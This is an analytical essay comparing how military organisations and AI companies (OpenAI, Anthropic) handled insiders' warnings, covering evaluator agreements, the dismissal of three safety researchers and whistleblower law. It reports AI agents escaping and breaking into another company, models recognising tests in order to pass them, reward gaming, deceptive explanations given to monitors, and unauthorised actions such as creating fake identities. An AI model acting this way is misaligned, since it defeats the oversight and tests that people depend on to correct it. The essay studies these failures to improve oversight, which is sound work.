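A tester's credibility depends partly on its funding. METR lives on donations, takes no payment for its evaluations, and recently raised about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a company's goodwill to stay funded. However, companies give it free use of their models, and Anthropic could decline to renew its access. The director of the Pentagon's test office can also lose the job, but Congress would still require the Defense Department to have a test office.

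OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, investigating whether models could work against their developers in secret and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and plans a separate test of its monitors.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models do as their developers intend.
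- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Each assessor gets the access its task requires, which is less than the general access an employee has. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise when it presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, the voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed in September.

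Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Under this rule, if an engineer told Apollo that her manager had dismissed a report of an escaped agent in a conversation that left no record, Apollo could publish her account only if OpenAI confirmed it. She would have bypassed her manager, but her warning would still need the company's approval. OpenAI can defend the rule as a guard against rumour, and it does less harm when Apollo can find the evidence itself, in a log or transcript.

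Even an independent, well-informed assessor may not know what to measure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who reviewed the break-in, wrote in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. By contrast, anyone can see the damage when a rocket hits a loaded Bradley. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she warns that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", since companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Her point is a reason to publish the evidence as well as the verdict, which redactions prevent.

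### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on insiders who will talk to them. In early October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's review.

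OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In a note dated 9 October, reprinted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and not only in dealing with outside evaluators.

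The researchers dispute this:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
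| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had once needed access for work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it |

The fired OpenAI safety researchers said in an open letter that board members and senior executives had known about their outside contacts. They also denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's new model designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Wang said that when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, she told the executive.

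Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the review. Disappearing messages would worry any security department because they destroy the record of what someone shared. But people also use them routinely for private conversation, so they are weak evidence that anyone shared a secret.

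Outsiders can't tell who is right while OpenAI keeps its findings private. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, including people who work on safety. It would help most to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules. If it had usually just reminded them of the rules, the researchers' suspicion would be much better supported.

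Their colleagues had to draw their own conclusions without this information. In a letter quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the three wrote that the way OpenAI had announced the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. An engineer who can't tell which conversation with METR got Korbak fired will probably avoid them all, whereas Major Carter in Mesopotamia knew which remarks had angered the general. OpenAI could have reduced that fear by stating exactly what its staff may share.

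Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. So far it has not, and six weeks later OpenAI signed METR as one of four assessors.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the first report by saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

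The letter asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. It also pointed out that OpenAI had replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring. A letter from members of Congress can embarrass a company but, unlike a subpoena, can't compel an answer.

In 2024 OpenAI removed contract terms that required departing staff to stay silent and that let the company take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman said he wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. That June, current and former employees published an open letter complaining that people who spoke up had no whistleblower protection, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

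### Leaving, and staying together

Some people give their warning by resigning. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had made him more afraid that companies could not control what they were building.

Coxon's colleagues had heard his warning before. One Anthropic employee wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. Within days, safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made similar statements under their own names while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. Amodei published his call for a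 slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but the worry had been growing since July, so Coxon may have affected little more than the timing.

Resigning makes a warning more believable, since few people give up a well-paid job to say something they don't mean, but it doesn't show that the warning is right. Coxon's warning was about the whole direction of the industry, and no quick test could confirm or refute it. A person who leaves also loses access to new evidence and is no longer there to object to the company's next decision. When Dstl's team considered withdrawing from the Ajax project, its division head kept the team there for much the same reason.

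Staff have also tried to act together. In July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. In September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She urged those who stay to think about how to use their leverage.

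A group is harder to dismiss than one person. But many of the letter's signatories had read the same messages and knew of the same incident, so their signatures are not a thousand independent reports. The letter was better evidence of how many researchers wanted a slowdown, and a company has reason to care about that because it can't train models without them.

Executives who agree with their staff may still hesitate to act alone. Altman told employees in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Two people told The New York Times that companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed to pause together. If one company slowed down alone, others, including some in China, might simply get ahead.

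### What the law covers

A whistleblower law can't make an executive listen, but it can make punishing the messenger more expensive. The main laws and proposals protect different people:

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate |
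| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of certain EU laws | The company's own channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and substantial, specific dangers to the public | Federal authorities, Congress or people in the company |

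SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The OpenAI team that saw agents reach the internet in May 2026 might not have considered that a catastrophic risk. The engineer most likely to notice such an event may also work on maintaining servers rather than assessing risk, and so fall outside the group the law protects. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors. Other California law protects employees more generally, but mainly when they report something illegal, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

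The largest developers must also give protected employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. They must update the employee monthly on their response and tell their officers and directors about reports at least quarterly. This is better than an email to a busy executive, but a quarter is a long time when agents can go from a message board to a break-in within two months.

The federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. It would still require a danger to be "substantial and specific", and the two OpenAI employees' general complaint about monitoring might not have met that test.

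The EU directive has the most useful rule on proof. If a worker makes a protected report and then suffers harm, such as dismissal, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. The worker does not have to prove that the report caused the harm. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have to give a court its reasons for dismissing the three researchers, provided their disclosures qualified. But most of the leading American companies' researchers work in the United States, where they would have difficulty relying on the directive.

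The three laws also omit private evaluators such as METR from the people an employee may take a concern to. Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and by his account OpenAI dismissed him over how he did it. As companies bring in more evaluators, more employees will be in his position, and their protection will depend mostly on the contract between the evaluator and the company.

Under an audit law, such as the one in Illinois, an auditor can examine a company without waiting for anyone to complain. But auditors still have to know where to look. If an auditor had visited OpenAI in June 2026, the quickest way to find the agents' message board would have been to ask the people who had already seen it.

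## What the cases share, and how military command differs from AI company governance

In all seven cases, someone close to the work saw or suspected a fault before the people in charge acted on it. The spring 2025 case covers two release decisions, so it has two rows in the table.

| Case | Who warned | How far the warning got | Why leaders discounted it | Delay | What changed the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
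| Mesopotamia | Transport officers and a ship's doctor | The commander-in-chief in India, and only partly to London | Economy, and reassuring official reports | 17 months for the first purpose-built tug, three for an inquiry into the wounded | Complaints from outside the army, and new people in charge |
| Stalingrad | Air commanders | Hitler, through the army's chief of staff | Göring's promise, and the earlier airlift at Demyansk | Ten weeks, until the surrender | Nothing |
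| Mark 14 torpedo | Submarine captains | The Bureau of Ordnance | The Bureau blamed the crews | 21 months | Firing tests, with senior admirals behind them |
| Challenger | Booster engineers | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall, but not the launch director | The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail | One night for the cold, eight years for the joint | The accident |
| Ajax | Trials crews and government scientists | The minister, after about a year | Optimism, a fixed date and a faulty calculator | About a year to the first driving ban | Independent measurements |
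| GPT-4o | OpenAI's expert testers | The leaders who approved the launch | Users preferred the new version | Four days after launch | Users' complaints |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Anthropic largely accepted it | None | Anthropic's own tests had found much the same fault |
| OpenAI's agents | Two employees; an internal team also saw agents escape | Executives received the employees' general complaint, but apparently not news of the escape | Reportedly the release schedule; hacking also looked normal in a hacking test | Eight weeks from the first sighting | Another alarm, and a break-in at another company |

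### Patterns and exceptions

The deaf effect occurs most often. Hitler, the Bureau of Ordnance, Thiokol's managers and the leaders who launched the GPT-4o update all received warnings they could understand, but carried on. Filtering did more harm than the deaf effect in Mesopotamia, in the Ajax programme and in OpenAI's tests of its agents. Both contributed to the Challenger disaster, since managers overruled the engineers and Reinartz then decided not to tell his superior.

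Fear clearly silenced officers in Mesopotamia, but there is less sign of it in the other cases. Silence is probably more common than it appears from these cases, because historians and reporters learned of them from people who spoke up or left a record. When a whole workforce keeps quiet, an inquiry may conclude that nobody had noticed the fault.

The Navy relied on its depth recorder, the Army on its exposure calculator and OpenAI on its A/B test, but none of these measurements could have revealed the problem. The leaders were acting on numerical evidence, while the people warning them often had only impressions.

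Earlier success misled people in Mesopotamia, at Stalingrad and at NASA. Deadlines mattered for Challenger and Ajax, and reportedly at OpenAI in 2026, but they don't explain why people denied that the Mark 14 torpedo was faulty. Deliberate deception was rare, and Göring is the clearest example. No case proves escalation of commitment, though it may explain Admiral Christie's continued support for the magnetic exploder.

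Leaders seldom changed course because of the original warning. They usually needed evidence that they could not blame on the person complaining, such as a hole in a net. Anthropic already had such evidence when Apollo's advice arrived.

### Leaving and speaking up

An officer who thinks an order is disastrous can object, but usually can't resign in the middle of a campaign, and refusing the order may be a crime. An AI researcher who objects to a company's decision can resign the same day. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways of responding to an organisation in decline, which are leaving it (exit) and complaining to try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps people in the organisation long enough to complain, and their complaints have more force because they might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most may leave first.

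Soldiers could object but not quit, and their superiors could punish them for objecting, as Major Carter and General Cowper found in Mesopotamia. But people who knew about a fault generally stayed close to it. American submarine captains went back to sea with the same faulty torpedoes and kept sending in reports.

AI researchers fairly often quit over their concerns. In February 2026, Axios' *AI+* (2026) described experts at several companies quitting in protest or going public with their fears. PBS (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

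Resignations can make a company's staff look more confident than they were. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it should stop training new models, and ten of them resign. The share who want to stop falls from 30% to 22%, though the models are no safer. An executive who asks the remaining researchers what they think might be wrongly reassured.

### Promotions, shares and release dates

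An officer's promotion depends largely on superiors, who may have chosen the equipment the officer is complaining about. The Navy also removed submarine captains who sank too few ships. Captains who missed therefore had good reason to blame their torpedoes, whether the torpedoes were faulty or the captains had aimed badly, and the Bureau could not easily tell which was true.

Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, so a warning that delays a release may cost them money. If an engineer holds $2 million in shares and a delay would lower the price by 5%, speaking up costs her $100,000 even if nobody punishes her. Her manager may lose more. But the shares can also make her more willing to speak up, because somebody with $2 million can afford to lose a job.

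In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the two companies' leaders, as they prepared to sell shares to the public, had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

Military programme managers compete for money, although armies don't sell shares as companies do. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes American overconfidence in new weapons partly to a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services, and managers who oversell their programmes to get resources. One example is the rail gun, which fires projectiles using electromagnetism. Officials and contractors called it revolutionary, and the US Navy spent about $500 million on it over 15 years. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly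 and ships could not supply enough power. Managers in both the military and AI companies can gain by promising too much, but military managers are more likely to have changed posts by the time the promise fails.

### From the tester to the chief

Carter's warning had to go up the official chain through Hathaway, Nixon, Duff and Hardinge before it reached Chamberlain in London, and each layer might have lost or softened it. OpenAI's two worried employees avoided that risk by emailing its top executives directly, as did the member of staff who messaged Altman himself after the break-in.

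Short reporting chains helped OpenAI less than this suggests. The people who found the agents' message board in June needed to tell the people who would deal with an outage in July, who were in another part of the company, not above them. A company with few layers can still lose a report this way, particularly if nobody has a duty to pass it to other teams. Armies have more rules about who reports what to whom, but the rules don't always help, as the confusion between Ajax's two official reporting chains showed.

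### Who gets hurt

In the military cases, the people on the front line were themselves harmed or at risk. Soldiers at Stalingrad starved, submarine crews risked their lives to fire dud torpedoes, and the Ajax crews risked their hearing. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, were in no danger from GPT-4o's flattery, and when OpenAI's agents escaped a year later, they attacked another company.

A company that counts only its own losses will take too many risks. Suppose stopping a test would cost the company $1 million, while a failure would cost it $2 million and outsiders $18 million. If it counts everyone's losses, it should stop once the probability of failure passes 5%, but if it counts only its own, it will carry on until the probability reaches 50%. Lawsuits such as California's can narrow this gap by making the company pay for harm to others.

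Commanders far from the fighting have a similar problem. Duff was in Simla or Delhi when he read about the wounded, and Hitler was in the Bavarian Alps when he told Sixth Army to stay where it was.

Researchers who think AI could kill everybody count themselves and their executives among the possible victims. An executive who agreed with their estimate would have as strong a reason to stop as any submarine captain. So researchers and executives probably disagree about how large the danger is, or about whether one company could reduce it by stopping alone.

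### Faults that a test may not show

The sonar operator on USS *Tinosa* could hear a dud torpedo hit the tanker the submarine was attacking, but a dangerous AI model might pass its tests by recognising them and behaving well until they are over. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said in September that models are getting better at working out when somebody is watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

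A passed safety test can be almost worthless to executives if unsafe models recognise the test. Suppose that one new model in five is unsafe, that safe models pass 95% of the time, and that unsafe ones pass 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 20% to less than 3%. If unsafe models recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 19%, and a tester who is still uneasy has no evidence to show the executives.

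Testers may also have less of a model's written reasoning to check. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. The company said this was unintentional and denied that the model was thinking in some hidden way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, considered the loss of insight "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

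Models also still fail in ways that testers can see. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The Mark 14 torpedo's faults stayed hidden from the Navy for years, but a torpedo could not change its behaviour in response to being tested.

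### Secrecy and outside inquiry

The US Navy kept its magnetic exploder secret, which also hid it from American engineers who might have found its faults. AI companies that protect their methods from competitors likewise make it harder for outsiders to check their claims, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

After a military failure, a parliament or government can open the records. The Mesopotamia Commission printed telegrams that embarrassed the generals who had sent them. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in mostly saw the week of records that OpenAI had asked them to study. California's lawsuit could eventually produce the rest of the records.

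This contrast has more to do with democratic government than with armies. Hitler answered to no commission, and historians had to work out his decision from diaries, surviving messages and memoirs.

### An enemy or a competitor

Waiting can be deadly in war. British generals attacked in early 1916 without enough boats because they believed the garrison at Kut was about to starve. Inc. Russia points out that an AI company may lose customers and its technical lead by waiting. That is a much smaller loss, unless a competitor would use the lead dangerously.

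Many people in the industry fear this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Some evidence suggests that competitors do step in when a company holds back. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

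Competition of this kind makes a warning less useful to a leader. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, stopping might prevent only a quarter of the expected harm. The probability of failure would then have to be four times as high to justify stopping, for example 40% instead of 10%.

Competing companies can agree to slow down more easily than enemies at war can. Inc. Russia reports that Pachocki has proposed a shared limit on model capabilities, beyond which companies would need extra safeguards, but no binding agreement exists. A company can also hold back alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

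### Researchers and executives in November 2026

On 24 November Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problems, and others wanted to stop training new models.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main concerns. Models trained with rewards can find ways to earn them without doing what their developers want, including by getting round safeguards. The most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, several employees thought executives had lost touch with the danger and would put profit first.

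Executives at both companies argue that powerful AI could bring medical breakthroughs, faster science and a better quality of life. If they are right, delay would also harm people. They also say that China could overtake the United States if American companies hold back. Amodei maintains that speed and safety need not conflict. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that he promised Anthropic would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control.

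The companies had made some costly decisions as well as promises. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. OpenAI had paused some training, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and, according to Inc. Russia, set up a system called Control Room that can quickly stop dangerous computing jobs. Anthropic also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It was right, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

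The executives' argument about benefits is serious, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. Medical breakthroughs would justify a small risk more easily than a large one, and the benefits, like the risk, are forecasts. An executive who wants to carry on needs an estimate of the risk, and staff who no longer trust the tests are challenging the basis for any such estimate.

The two dozen people in Axios' account could be a small minority of the staff, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* notes that the employees who feared for safety were unnamed. Outsiders can't examine the unreleased models to see who is right. But the executives have evidently heard the warning, so another reporting channel would not settle the disagreement.

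They also have new reasons to worry about how investors will react. IBTimes UK reports that on the day the Axios article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, in premarket trading. The timing may have been a coincidence.

### Where the comparison fails

Armies spend much of their time at peace. Ajax's managers had a contractor, a budget and a promised deadline, so their position was more like an AI company's than Lockwood's in 1942. Challenger was part of a civilian programme, and the people who reversed the advice not to launch worked for a private company.

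Officers in the same force also behaved differently. Lockwood ran tests to check his captains' complaints, while Christie kept using the magnetic exploder after Nimitz had abandoned it. AI companies differ too. Nearly all the evidence here concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may not apply to how Google or Meta handles warnings.

The AI record covers about a year and a half, and the companies wrote much of it themselves. Historians of the Mark 14 could check American captains' claims against Japanese records. Hayward was still correcting the usual story about Göring and Stalingrad more than 50 years after the battle. OpenAI's internal messages, if they become public, could change the account of 2026 as much.

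### Knowing how it ended

Nearly all these cases ended badly, and knowing that makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). He gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. He told some students nothing about what had happened and told the others that one of the outcomes was the true one, though for most of them it wasn't. He then asked all the students how likely each outcome had been.

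Students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He calculated that news of an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

When Fischhoff asked another group of students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Kemball's warning about steamers now stands out for the same reason, but officials in London first saw it alongside a list of boats.

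Witnesses can have this problem too. In a related study, people estimated the probability of various events happening on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. An engineer or general could honestly remember being surer of a disaster than he was. Richthofen's diary and the Ajax trials unit's messages are therefore better evidence than testimony given after the event.

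FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision higher when it turns out well, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had the same information in both versions. Across seven such pairs, the average difference was 0.70. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the study with 692 participants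 and found the same bias.

By this reasoning, launching Challenger would have been just as bad a decision if the seals had held. But an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew. OpenAI has not published the reasons its staff gave for letting the tests continue in June 2026, so the break-in is some evidence that their advice was bad.

Baron and Hershey also remark that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well. Suppose leaders dismiss 1,000 warnings and 50 of them are correct. If inquiries examine only the resulting failures, they will describe 50 leaders who should have listened and none of the 950 who were right.

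The same problem affects any pattern in the seven cases. If nine programmes in ten are working to a tight deadline, about six out of any seven disasters will involve one, even if deadlines do no harm. To find out whether they do, a researcher would need a collection of warnings recorded before anyone knew which were correct.

### The Berlin airlift, 1948–49

Five years after the Stalingrad airlift failed, the Berlin airlift succeeded despite doubts that looked just as well founded. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut road, rail and water traffic to the western sectors of Berlin, where about 2.5 million people lived. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, telephoned General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, and asked whether his aircraft could carry coal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Berlin Airlift* quotes LeMay as replying, "We can haul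 anything," before he asked how much coal Clay wanted.

On the first day, 26 June, the aircraft carried 80 tons. Berlin needed 3,439 tons a day, which looked impossible with the few C-47 transports available, according to HistoryNet. No air force had ever sustained a city by air alone, and people in the Allied countries expected winter to make the task harder. Ernst Reuter, the city's mayor-elect, thanked Clay for trying but told him Berliners knew the city didn't have a chance.

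The doubters' arithmetic was correct. A C-47 carried about three tons, so supplying the city would have taken some 1,150 landings a day, or one every 75 seconds. But the Americans brought in C-54s, which carried about ten tons each and could deliver the same amount with one landing every four minutes. Deliveries averaged just over 2,000 tons a day in July, kept rising through the winter, and passed 8,000 in April 1949. The Soviets lifted the blockade on 12 May.

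The airlift continued until September. The introduction to Milton (1998), a memoir by the airlift's former chief of staff, gives totals of nearly 2.3 million tons carried, 277,000 flights and 77 people killed.

| | Stalingrad | Berlin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People to supply | About 250,000 | About 2.5 million |
| Tons needed each day | 300 at the very least | 3,439 |
| Average tons delivered each day | 116 | About 5,000 |
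| Enemy action | Attacks on aircraft and airfields | Almost none |

LeMay's promise sounds much like Göring's, and if the airlift had failed, historians might well quote it as an example of the same recklessness. But the two decisions differed in ways people could see at the time. West Berlin had several weeks of food and coal in store, so the Americans could start small and find out how much they could deliver. The Luftwaffe was short of transports and had no large reserve of bigger ones to draw on. Truman could also still negotiate or withdraw if the airlift fell short, whereas every week of waiting made it harder for Sixth Army to escape.

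At a meeting on 22 July, almost four weeks into the airlift, Truman decided to expand it. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, warned him that a larger airlift would dangerously weaken American air strength elsewhere. Truman accepted the risk. No major war broke out elsewhere during the airlift, so nobody found out whether Vandenberg was right.
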